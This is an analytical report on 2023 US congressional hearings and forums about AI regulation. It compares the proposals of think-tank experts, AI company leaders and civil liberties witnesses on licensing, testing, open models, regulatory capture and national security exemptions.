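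Murdick wanted Congress to develop ways to manage AI's harms at home and not be deterred by fear that China would overtake the United States. He called China a "peer innovator" that was never far ahead or far behind, and "not 10 feet tall." In June he said its leaders were not making the deployment of large language models a priority because they feared losing control over what people read. He gave no evidence of how much this was slowing Chinese developers, but his advice did not really depend on it.

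### Allen: falling costs and general-purpose systems

Some weapons have stayed out of the hands of small groups mainly because they cost too much and need too many experts. Allen told the September hearing that these barriers were weakening, and his clearest example was air power. Insurgents had rarely had any, but during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State flew more than 300 missions in one month with drones that typically cost $650, about 100 of them to deliver explosives.

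He saw the same trend in biology. The American biological weapons program in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them technical experts, and officials then thought that was roughly the smallest program that could work. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with only a handful of trained scientists, although its biological attacks failed. Since then, Allen said, gene editing had become cheap enough for amateurs to alter viruses. As a last example, he said he could make a deepfake video on his laptop that was better than the effects in Hollywood films from 20 years before.

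These examples are better evidence for the trend than for AI's part in it. Frontier models contributed little to cheap drones or gene editing. In his written statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Allen acknowledged that the United States did not then have a significant problem with drone terrorism. He argued that the necessary parts were available, as the parts for ransomware had been long before criminals used it widely. AI is responsible for deepfakes, but a deepfake program that runs on a laptop would fall far below any threshold for frontier models.

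Allen therefore suggested a separate rule for deepfakes, which would require software companies to leave a sign that computers can detect but viewers can't see. For example, a real face flushes slightly with each heartbeat, which software can detect in ordinary video, so the law could ban software from imitating the flush in forged faces. Romney objected that Russia, China or Iran would add it anyway. Allen agreed, and said the rule was for amateurs, who can download such a program but can't write one. He wanted to make malicious acts harder and accepted that he could not make them impossible. But the program he had described on his laptop was open source, so anyone with the skill could alter it and share the altered version, and the rule would probably have stopped even fewer amateurs than he hoped.

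He was more worried about systems that could do many things. From about 2012 to 2020, he said, most AI did a single job, such as finding military vehicles in satellite images, and existing regulators handled it fairly well. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for example, must still obey anti-discrimination laws. But ChatGPT would give advice on medicine, personal finance and the design of a nuclear submarine, and no existing agency is responsible for all of those.

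Allen wrote in his statement that more general rules "should take the form of a licensing regime for the most advanced AI models," together with a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. He did not repeat this at the hearing, where he said only that Congress should consider a new agency, or a new office inside an existing one, and that he had just hired staff to work out a proposal. Senators who had not read the statement could have left without knowing that two of the three witnesses wanted the government to be able to withhold permission from developers. His licensing recommendation is one sentence long and names no threshold, test or licensing body, so it shows his position but gives little detail about how licensing would work.

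He also told the senators to design rules for systems far better than those of 2023. He said AI would be 1,000 times better in 20 years if it followed Moore's Law, under which computers double in speed every two years for the same price, and that AI research had been moving faster than that. Ten doublings do make a computer about 1,000 times faster, but they don't make a model running on it 1,000 times more capable in any obvious sense. His advice to plan for much stronger systems was still sound, because an agency built around ChatGPT's abilities would have become outdated quickly.

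Allen thought that governments would have to cooperate on AI, but he wanted measures that would be useful even if they didn't. While he worked at the Pentagon, it repeatedly asked the Chinese military for talks on preventing military AI from causing an accidental war, and the Chinese refused every time. A domestic licensing system meets his standard because the United States can run it alone, although a rival could still build what American law forbids. Export controls on chips meet it only partly, since they don't need China's agreement but, as Allen told Hassan, do need help from allies because the United States has a smaller share of the world economy than it had after the Second World War. He asked for more money and staff for BIS, which enforces the controls.

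Allen's proposals, like Murdick's, depended heavily on capable officials, which made at least one senator uneasy. James Lankford of Oklahoma asked who would own government data, such as scans of vehicles at the border, after a company had used it to train AI. Murdick suggested a data trust, whose managers would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people in the data. He recalled a Homeland Security contract that had failed to give the government ownership of its data, so it had to pay each time it extracted them. Allen thought the right answer varied too much from case to case to be set by statute, and that officials needed training and flexibility, but Lankford replied that "bureaucratic flexibility" made the hair on the back of his neck stand up.

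Allen tried to reassure Romney by comparing AI to electricity. Early electrical systems started fires and killed electrical workers, and companies and government agencies made them safe through years of deliberate effort. Allen said AI was neither inherently safe nor inherently dangerous, and that the outcome would depend on similar work. The comparison supports Murdick's approach as much as Allen's, because engineers and regulators learned a great deal from those fires. It is less useful for a technology whose first serious accident might be very large, which may be why Allen wanted licenses for the most advanced models.

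### Puglisi and Jensen on China and the intelligence agencies

Anna Puglisi of CSET told the Senate Energy Committee in September that the United States needed updated policies for dealing with China and other countries in academia and research, according to CSET. She addressed how knowledge leaves American institutions, an issue Alstott had raised only in relation to the theft of models.

Benjamin Jensen of CSIS advised the Senate Intelligence Committee on how to use AI well. His written statement described an analyst who disagrees with a model's warning about Chinese malware but can't explain why, because the analyst was never taught basic data science. He wanted intelligence agencies to retrain their staff, cut the layers of middle management that block experiments, and secure enough data and computing power to keep their models up to date. He proposed no rules for the developers of frontier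 models.

Jensen described how AI could contribute to a war in ways that tests before release would probably miss. He asked the senators to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis in 2030, with AI on all sides. The tools would tend to speed up decisions that leaders ought to slow down, and the models would be working on events unlike those in their data. An enemy might also corrupt the data so that every computer mistook a school bus for a missile launcher. Jensen proposed updating models constantly, and he expected the side that updated fastest to win. He did not explain how anyone would check a model that changed during a crisis.

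A month later he and William Hannas of CSET appeared before a House Judiciary subcommittee at a hearing on intellectual property theft, cybersecurity and AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *IP and Strategic Competition with China*, 2023).

### The national security forum

On the morning of December 6, at the AI Insight Forum on long-term risk, Hannas and Chang (2023), in *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios*, presented CSET's work on risk mitigation and the possible long-term harm from AI. At the afternoon forum on national security, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, asked how the Pentagon could buy the best AI and how the country could encourage startups to build it. The only risks he listed were those that adversaries would pose "if we let them get ahead on advanced AI."

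The written statements from the think-tank speakers mostly answered those questions. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Allen made four requests, all about the Defense Department, and did not mention licensing or frontier models. He wanted shared computing and data systems, because each weapons program was building its own and these could barely exchange data. He wanted permanent budget programs for a few important uses, such as cheap autonomous drones. He also wanted Congress to change the spending rules that made it hard for commands in the field to test new systems and supply data, and he wanted military staff to be able to earn promotion for technical skill. He thought the department's own policies and processes held it back more than the state of the technology did. He had been asked about a different subject than the one he wrote about in September, and nothing he said here contradicts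 that earlier work.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general from CNAS, gave slightly more space to danger in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (Shanahan, 2023). Ten of his 12 headings for recommendations are about adopting AI faster or organizing the military to use it. Under these ten, he recommends larger "AI bets," career-long tracking of people with AI skills, and regular comparisons of American, Chinese and Russian progress, and he asks defense leaders to accept more risk.

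The other two headings concern safety. Shanahan wanted every military AI system tested throughout its life, including by red teaming, and thought this was compatible with moving quickly. He also wanted talks with China. He wrote that each side believed the other was rapidly building military AI, and that each might rush out systems that were "untested, unproven, and potentially unsafe." His concern here was what the two armed forces would do with AI, and he did not ask for any control over the companies training the largest models.

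Michèle Flournoy, also of CNAS, submitted *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy 2023), an article she had published in *Foreign Affairs* in October. She argued against a pause in AI development, saying that stopping American progress was impossible because the mathematics and the skills had already spread widely and the commercial rewards were large. She also thought it would be a mistake, because China might then gain the stronger military. Matheny had rejected a pause too, but only because he doubted that anyone could verify one. Flournoy's claim of impossibility does not account for the supply of chips. Few organizations have enough of them to train a frontier model, and RAND's whole approach depended on that.

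One paragraph of her article covered the wider dangers of AI, mentioning disinformation, discrimination in hiring, automated cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the May 2023 letter in which the heads of almost every major American AI lab warned of a threat to humanity's existence. She gave much more space to how AI could go wrong in war, for example by mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target. Her remedies were for the Pentagon to put more money into safety research, get full information from suppliers about their training data, and strengthen testing.

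Flournoy suggested that the Pentagon consider requiring suppliers to meet strict cybersecurity and data protection standards, which she thought could make AI safer for everyone. Her proposal resembles Matheny's plan to use federal contracts, but his would have covered private developers that rented computers from a federal contractor as well as companies that wanted to sell to the government. She went further than RAND on international enforcement, and wanted countries that agreed on rules for AI to threaten violators with sanctions, criminal charges and, in extreme cases, military action.

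The rest of her program was about people and money. She proposed a digital service academy with free tuition in return for at least five years in government, a part-time reserve of technology workers, and specialists trained to buy software quickly. She also wanted much the same changes to immigration rules as Murdick. In the 2023 lottery for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, the government selected 110,791 of 758,994 eligible registrations, less than 15 percent.

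The fourth think-tank speaker, Puglisi (2023), focused on China. In *Written Statement for Senate AI Insight Forum*, she said she had spent most of her career studying how China develops science and technology, including its efforts to acquire them.

These four were a small minority at the forum. Senator Chuck Schumer's office also listed eight executives from companies that had done business with the military or intelligence agencies (Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril, Shield AI, Scale AI, Booz Allen Hamilton, Vannevar Labs and CrowdAI), the head of the aerospace industry's trade association and an adviser to an investment firm. In *Brandon Tseng's statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, Tseng (2023) asked on behalf of Shield AI for waivers from regulation for national security AI, stable funding and contracting reform. Flournoy disclosed in her article that she had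 advised Shield AI and still advised Rhombus Power, another defense AI company, and the article describes products from both. Her arguments for faster adoption may be right, but companies she had advised would gain from it.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) listed three points on which he believed the participants agreed. American leadership in AI gives the country an advantage that can strengthen its security. Keeping that lead requires "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry." And because only China can compete with the United States in AI, any effort on AI and national security must account for that competition.

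He had made the first and third points in his opening remarks, in almost the same words, before anyone else had spoken, so they are poor evidence of what the discussion produced. The request for more money was new, and it matches what Allen, Shanahan and Flournoy had written, as well as what Tseng wanted for his company. But Allen had emphasized the Pentagon's rules and careers at least as much, and more money would not change those. Shanahan's talks with China and Flournoy's standards for suppliers are also missing, as is everything from the two civil liberties speakers. That morning, by contrast, Schumer had listed among the agreed points that AI poses "both immediate and long-term risks" if nobody keeps it in check (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*).

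## What AI company leaders asked Congress for

Several leaders of companies that built frontier models asked Congress for regulation in 2023. Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois said in May that he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." The executives at the forum on national security later that year, in December, mostly wanted contracts and funding.

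Each company's requests depended largely on what it sold. OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept their models private and charged for access, accepted government checks on the most powerful models, as did Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Witnesses from Hugging Face and Meta, which shared models openly, and from Nvidia, which sold AI chips, preferred rules for particular uses or common standards.

| Date (2023) | Witness | Main AI business | On licensing frontier models | Main request |
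|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Access to closed models | In favor | New agency, required tests, outside audits |
| May 16 | Christina Montgomery, IBM | AI for other businesses | "Potentially," for some tools | Rules for high-risk uses |
| June 22 | Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Hosting open models | Preferred rules for uses | Support for open research and software |
| July 25 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Access to closed models | Wanted tests that models must pass | Testing, secure supply chain, money for NIST |
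| September 12 | Brad Smith, Microsoft | Cloud computing and AI products | In favor | Independent agency, "safety brakes" |
| September 12 | William Dally, Nvidia | AI chips | Only for high-risk uses | Reliance on existing rules for each sector |
| September 19 | Yann LeCun, Meta | Models free to download | Defended open release | Shared standards for transparency and testing |

### Altman's licensing agency

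Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in his opening statement that the government "might consider" licensing and testing models above some level of capability. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses for two or three rules in plain English. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities," with the power to take the license away. He would require models to pass specific tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

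He did not think the models of 2023 needed a license. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that licensing would matter as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman which models the law should require a license for. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing that went into a model, though officials would have to raise or lower that threshold as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate what people do or believe or to help create new biological agents, but he thought it would be harder to write. Officials find out what a model can do by testing it, so under a capability threshold a company might finish training a model before anyone knew that it needed a license.

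When Durbin asked how an American agency could deal with AI from abroad, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could set some international standards because there were few competitive AI chips and it had power over their suppliers. He did not ask for new controls on chips in that answer.

Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with him at the same hearing. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the most dangerous uses. Companies would have to assess how a high-risk system might affect the public, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. When Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said she didn't think so. She softened her position somewhat under further questions, telling Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey that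 she could imagine a specialized agency.

### Amodei's required tests

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited Matheny's March testimony when he appeared before the same subcommittee, and much of what he asked for resembled RAND's proposals. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) made three requests. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

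Amodei's second request was for tests during training and again before release, starting with tests for threats to national security. Anthropic and six other companies had just promised the White House that they would do some testing voluntarily. Amodei wanted Congress to make tests compulsory and keep any model that failed off the market. Third, he asked for money to improve the tests, because the science of testing AI was far less developed than the science of testing cars and airplanes. He suggested that NIST oversee the process.

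Amodei's proposal was much like licensing, though he did not call it that, because a company would have to pass a government-mandated test before releasing a model. The main difference is that Altman's agency could revoke a developer's license and put it out of business, whereas Amodei's tests would judge one model at a time. Amodei was also more open about the drawbacks, writing that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome." He expected control of the supply chain to give the United States a large enough lead to allow for the delay.

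Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked whether to restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that and was more worried about American technology ending up in the wrong places. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, also shows that he would accept either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones, provided that Congress acted fast. He expected the biological danger to arrive in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

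He agreed with the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, that companies should have to report serious incidents. He also supported recalls, because he expected tests to pass at least one model that turned out to be dangerous. He said the whole regulatory apparatus would be "a rubber stamp" if nobody could measure the risks.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Smith, Microsoft's president, and Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, appeared together at the subcommittee's September hearing. A few days earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license the developers of advanced models. Smith supported the outline and asked for licenses for advanced models and high-risk uses, and for an independent agency with real oversight powers. He also wanted "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the power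 grid, so that people could always shut the AI off.

Microsoft had made a more detailed proposal in May in a policy paper, *Governing AI*. Developers would tell the government about large training runs in advance, have experts test the models before release, and run the most capable models only in licensed data centers. Cloud companies would follow a know-your-customer rule, which Matheny also wanted. Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest data centers and could expect to qualify for a license.

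Dally asked for much less. He said existing laws covered many uses of AI, and that the government could add licensing or certification for services in high-risk sectors. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He told the senators that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development, since developers abroad could buy chips from other suppliers and a finished model could be carried anywhere.

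This is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told the same senators about American power over the chip supply. Nvidia had more at stake because it dominated the market for AI chips, and the October 2022 export controls had already stopped it from selling its best ones to China.

### The case for open models

Delangue told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee that he preferred rules on how AI is used, and that open research had put the United States ahead. He also argued that openness makes AI safer. If a company publishes a model, universities, civil society groups and officials can check it for bias and other faults without relying on the company's word. Small businesses can also build on it, which he thought would keep a few large companies from gaining too much power.

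Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who testified beside Altman, said that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4, its best model at the time, had learned from. Without that information, independent scientists couldn't trace the model's biases to their source, or tell whether a good test score came from skill or from having seen the answers.

Outside scrutiny helps less against people who want to do harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the July hearing that anyone could cheaply retrain a published model for a new purpose, such as trolling. He wanted the government to stop companies from publishing more large models. Amodei thought the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but he was very concerned about the more powerful ones he expected within two or three years.

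LeCun made an argument like Delangue's to the Senate Intelligence Committee, saying it was better to develop AI openly than to leave it to a handful of companies working in private. Meta had released Llama 2 in July, and most businesses could download and use it for free. LeCun welcomed work with regulators on transparency, red teaming and safety measures, and wanted democracies to agree on common standards. Such standards can cover how a company tests a model while still letting the company decide whether to publish it.

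### Did licensing serve the companies that asked for it?

Marcus raised this worry at Altman's hearing. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont had asked what could go wrong with an AI agency, and Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. He said the rules might do nothing except burden small companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it." He still wanted an agency, and he wanted AI systems to pass a safety review before wide release, as new medicines do. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI startups, was much harsher. In a June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he accused some AI executives of wanting a cartel protected by the government.

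The charge had some merit. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a law requiring such testing would have cost it little extra. A new competitor would have had to pay for the same work before earning anything.

Licensing would also have been hardest on companies that publish their models. Meta could not cut off a dangerous user who had downloaded Llama, so a strict agency might have refused to let Meta publish it at all. That would have removed a free alternative to OpenAI's paid products.

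OpenAI was also less keen on rules for its existing products. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials not to classify its general-purpose models as "high risk" under the European Union's AI Act, a label that would have brought stricter requirements. This fits Altman's answer to Hirono, since the license he proposed was for models that did not yet exist.

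Altman had already responded to this charge. He told Welch that regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and should not slow down startups or open-source projects. He told Booker that having only a few developers at the frontier had its dangers but made those developers easier to watch.

This answer works for a startup that stays small, but one that caught up with OpenAI would cross the threshold and need a license just as it became a serious rival. By then it would already have spent heavily, since Bengio put the cost of training a large model at about $100 million. Testing would probably cost little by comparison, although a six-month delay might be a substantial burden.

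The price of computing already kept most companies from building frontier AI, and it made even successful newcomers depend on larger companies. When Hawley asked about Google's reported $300 million investment in Anthropic, Amodei said the figure sounded about right and that the money came with a commitment to spend on cloud computing. Farshchi had described the same kind of arrangement to the House in June.

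People with no frontier model to sell also wanted licensing. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for it at the July hearing, and Matheny had called for it in April. Their support doesn't rule out that OpenAI was acting in its own interest, because a company can profit from a rule that other people propose for good reasons. But Congress couldn't settle the merits of licensing by working out Altman's motives. Meta, Hugging Face and Nvidia had commercial reasons to oppose licensing, and those didn't settle its merits either.

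Blumenthal was more worried about what would happen after Congress created an agency. In May, he warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. In July, he said that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and that he wanted to let people sue AI companies directly as a check. All three witnesses, including Amodei, nodded.

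The charge came up again in December at the closed forum on long-term risk. Participants told Miller that the group quickly dismissed it, but that is weak evidence because OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the accused companies, were there. Russell offered stronger evidence against it when he said that the people who put the chance of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. If the industry as a whole had been exaggerating the danger to win protection from competitors, the people with a financial interest should have put the chance high.

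### How the companies' positions changed

Altman next testified to Congress on May 8, 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about competition with China. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against letting ill-considered regulation slow American AI. When the chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked him about a heavy-handed system of prior government approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous." Two years earlier, he had himself proposed prior approval for the most capable models.

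Smith, who had also supported licensing in 2023, was on the same panel, along with the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes all four as urging a hands-off approach. According to PBS, they all asked lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused Altman of now "opposing all meaningful regulation." That is slightly too strong, because Altman also told the senators that some policy was good and that he feared it going too far, but he had clearly abandoned licensing.

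The reversal weakens the theory that OpenAI had wanted licensing mainly to shut out rivals. OpenAI had more rivals in 2025, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave its models away, so it would have gained more from protection than before. A more likely explanation is that in 2023 the companies expected Congress to regulate them and wanted to influence how. By May 2025 President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and the Republicans who controlled Congress were talking about removing obstacles, so the companies had less reason to offer concessions.

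Anthropic's position changed less. In June 2025 Amodei argued in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and asked for a federal law that would make frontier developers publish how they test their models and reduce the dangers. He was still asking for regulation, but for a weaker form than in 2023, because a company could comply by publishing its methods and still release a model that had done badly on the tests.

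Meta became more cautious about openness. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it published as AI approached superintelligence.

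## What AI ethics and civil liberties witnesses asked Congress for

The licenses that OpenAI and Microsoft asked for, like RAND's independent assessments, were meant for the most powerful AI models. They would not have covered the computer system that Michigan used to look for unemployment fraud. Because of design errors, that system wrongly classified up to 40,000 people's claims as fraudulent. The state took money from people's wages and bank accounts, and some of those people went bankrupt. After years of lawsuits, the state paid the victims millions of dollars.

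In 2023, AI ethics researchers and civil liberties lawyers argued to Congress that automated systems were already hurting people through decisions about medical care, credit, work and policing, and that rules should address those harms first. They described many such cases. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, presented one to senators on March 8, testifying alongside Jason Matheny of RAND.

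### Harms that had already happened

The best argument for starting with these witnesses' requests was that they could identify people who had already been harmed. Michigan had already compensated people harmed by its software, while nobody in 2023 could show Congress a pandemic that an AI model had helped cause. The remedies also needed little new science. A regulator can find out which employers use a hiring tool, and discrimination in hiring is already illegal.

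A list of individual cases also understates the problem. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's record, Givens contrasted biased software with a "bad apple" in a personnel office, who turns away applicants at only one company. Many companies can buy the same software, which may then shut the same people out of a whole industry. Applicants often don't know that software has assessed them, so they can't complain, and regulators don't know either. The software can also harm employers. When a reporter answered an automated video interview in German, the software still found a 73 percent match with the company.

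Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, explained how machine-learning systems become biased. These systems derive their decision rules from past data instead of following rules written by hand. One company trained a system on its hiring history, which favored men, and the system learned to reject applicants whose résumés suggested they were women, for example by listing Smith College, even if the résumés didn't state their sex. Adding more data of the same kind would have made this worse. Venkatasubramanian wanted developers to check the data, the training method and the system's results once it was in use.

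He asked Congress to put duties into law for any automated system that meaningfully affects people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The system's owner would have to show that it works and doesn't discriminate, limit its use of personal data, explain it in understandable terms, and have people supervise it. Outsiders could check the documentation. The duties would apply to both government and companies, with the Federal Trade Commission overseeing the companies. Givens similarly recommended legislation like the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make companies assess and document the automated systems they use for important decisions.

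Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September that audits, transparency and efforts to reduce bias were necessary but only half measures, because a surveillance system can be accurate and unbiased and still give its owner too much power. He wanted firm limits on the most dangerous uses of AI and a duty of loyalty to stop companies from using it against people who trust them.

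### Chowdhury's four recommendations

Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at Accenture and Twitter, wanted Congress to concentrate on harms from AI already in use. At a House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing on June 22, Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia, an emergency physician, mentioned the *Terminator* films and asked what guardrails would keep people employed and safe. Chowdhury replied that "we are so far away from a Terminator" and gave the example of algorithms that had wrongly kept people of color off the waiting list for kidney transplants.

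Chowdhury did not name the algorithm. In the best-known case, doctors used a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and it gave Black patients a healthier score than other patients with the same result, so some joined the transplant waiting list later than they should have. The national transplant network banned the formula in 2022, and the next year it began restoring the waiting time that Black patients had lost. Such a formula can do great harm, but it is not AI in any modern sense, so the case is little evidence about frontier models. It does support her argument for outside scrutiny, since researchers could find the fault only because the formula was public.

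Her first recommendation was to give independent researchers access to AI models. She wanted the United States to match the European Union, whose Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from large online platforms, and Britain, where Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to let the government examine their models.

Second, Chowdhury asked for funding and legal protection for outside red teamers and ethical hackers, who look for faults so they can be fixed. Companies sometimes threaten to sue them. Representative Zoe Lofgren had once tried to protect noncommercial researchers from the main federal hacking law, but "large vested interests" had defeated her bill. Lofgren asked whether researchers could register with the government instead, and Chowdhury said that would be a great start if someone checked that their work was noncommercial.

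Chowdhury knew from experience that outsiders find things a company misses. At Twitter, her team had invited the public to look for bias in the program that cropped photos. People found two problems that her team of highly educated specialists had not thought of. Adding a single dot to a picture could change the crop, and the program tended to cut out people in camouflage because they blended into the background.

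Chowdhury's third proposal was a central technology body to support existing regulators with research and shared methods. She called it "non-regulatory" in her spoken testimony and a "technology oversight body" in her written statement. The second term sounds stronger, but she didn't describe a power to block products in either version. She was wary of broad licensing, which she thought would burden students and hobbyists. Fourth, she wanted the United States to take part in global oversight of problems too big for one country or company, such as child sexual abuse material and threats to democratic institutions.

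All four proposals would produce information or cooperation, but none would by itself make a company fix a fault. Chowdhury did see a need for some compulsion. She told Representative Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon that ethical guidelines should be voluntary, but when Representative Darrell Issa of California challenged this, she began to make an exception for "high risk cases" before he interrupted. She also said that existing laws already forbid some outcomes, regardless of the technology that produces them, and that Congress would have to fill the gaps.

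In December, Chowdhury (2023) told the House Oversight Committee that few people outside cybersecurity had known the term "red teaming" in June. By the time she testified, President Biden's executive order on AI had used it 15 times, and her organization, Humane Intelligence, had helped lead a large public red-teaming exercise with White House support.

### Where they agreed with the think tanks

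Matheny, Givens and Venkatasubramanian all told the March hearing that the government should set strict requirements for the AI it buys. Matheny added that an outside auditor could check whether systems met the safety requirements he wanted in federal purchases. He expected companies to build all their products to the same standard because it would make business sense. Under the more detailed process Venkatasubramanian described, an agency would first consult the people a system would affect. It would then buy the system for one specific task, share those people's data with the seller only under tight controls, and retest the system regularly.

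RAND's witnesses wanted outside testing mostly to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while the ethics witnesses wanted it to find out whether a system would treat people fairly and do what its seller promised. A single audit could rarely cover both, but both kinds of audit need trained auditors who don't work for the developer, and Chowdhury said there were too few of them.

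Among the think-tank experts, Dewey Murdick of CSET made the requests closest to those of the ethics witnesses. The incident reports he asked for would have recorded cases like Michigan's. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023), for the June hearing, he also wanted the government to examine the data and models behind systems with serious consequences, such as the algorithms courts use in sentencing. He repeated this in September, in *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (Murdick, 2023), although the subject that day was national security.

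They disagreed more about openness. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked in March about algorithms that push harmful material to children, Matheny warned against publishing large language models that people could misuse. Blumenthal replied that publication was one way to get transparency. These aims conflict less for research than the exchange suggests, because many of Chowdhury's tests need only a secure connection to the model. A company could let researchers test the model without giving them a file that a thief could copy.

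### Present harms and future catastrophe

At the end of the March hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked all three witnesses about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Givens left the other two to judge how likely AGI was, but thought it would raise many of the existing problems in a "supercharged" form. She thought government agencies could not yet respond properly to the AI that was already hurting people, and had to learn to do that before they could tackle anything harder.

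Venkatasubramanian said, "AGI does not keep me up at night." He worried about people going to jail because of an error in a machine learning system, and said a more advanced system would just make the same mistake. He predicted that more powerful AI would cause the same harms as AI in 2023, and that rules written for those harms would adjust as the technology improved.

Matheny said he didn't know when AGI would arrive. Whether it was near or far, he recommended outside tests and control of the hardware supply chain.

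Givens had the stronger argument. An agency that has investigated biased hiring tools will have staff who can question a developer and a record of how companies hide faults. Both would be useful with any later system. Venkatasubramanian's prediction is harder to defend. Matheny had testified at the same hearing that models that can write software might give many more people the kind of cyberweapons that only governments then had. That danger has no counterpart in hiring or welfare. The duties Venkatasubramanian proposed would apply to organizations that use AI to make decisions about people, and a criminal with a downloaded model would ignore them.

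RAND's proposals had the opposite gap, because a threshold of 10^26 training operations would have exempted Michigan's fraud system, the hiring tools and the kidney formula. Congress therefore had good reason to pass both sets of rules, which were largely compatible.

The two camps competed mainly for lawmakers' time, and they disagreed about which had been getting more of it. Senator Maggie Hassan opened the September 19 hearing by saying that Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's risks to public safety but less to catastrophic ones, such as AI helping terrorists get unconventional weapons. Chowdhury had complained in June that there weren't enough resources to fix the harms people were already suffering.

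At Hassan's hearing, Murdick said that some advocates spoke of threats they could already observe and others of existential risks they expected. "I think we need to find a common ground between these two communities," he told the senators, because the response to immediate threats would shape the response to later ones. He did not make this plea in his written statement, and he didn't say what an agreement would contain. It might have included the incident reports and independent auditors he also requested, since they would serve both groups, but they would not settle whether the government should be able to stop a model's release.

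A similar argument came up in December at the closed forum on long-term risk. Okezue Bell, the president of the nonprofit Fidutam, told Miller that many participants thought dealing with near-term problems would help prevent long-term ones. His organization feared that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger dangers. In her testimony that month, Chowdhury said that assurance before deployment should cover future risks as well as discrimination, but that civil rights violations needed immediate attention.

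### The exemption for security agencies

The sharpest difference was over surveillance. The surveillance Matheny discussed in March was China's, including its abuses in Xinjiang, and he wanted international standards that would protect privacy. He also told Hassan that American intelligence agencies should use AI to analyze public images and text about events like the war in Ukraine, because there was now too much to examine by hand. Civil liberties groups were worried about what American agencies were doing with similar tools at home.

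Two civil liberties lawyers attended the national security forum on December 6: Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Both objected that the new rules for the government's use of AI left out the security agencies.

Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, traced the national security exemption through three documents. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 told agencies to list their uses of AI, but it exempted the intelligence agencies entirely and excused the Defense Department from making lists. Biden's executive order of October 2023 kept those exclusions and added one for "national security systems," which include all intelligence activities and classified systems. The White House budget office then drafted detailed rules with the same gaps. The draft would also let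 an agency's chief AI officer waive the safeguards for sensitive law enforcement systems, and the public would not learn of the waiver.

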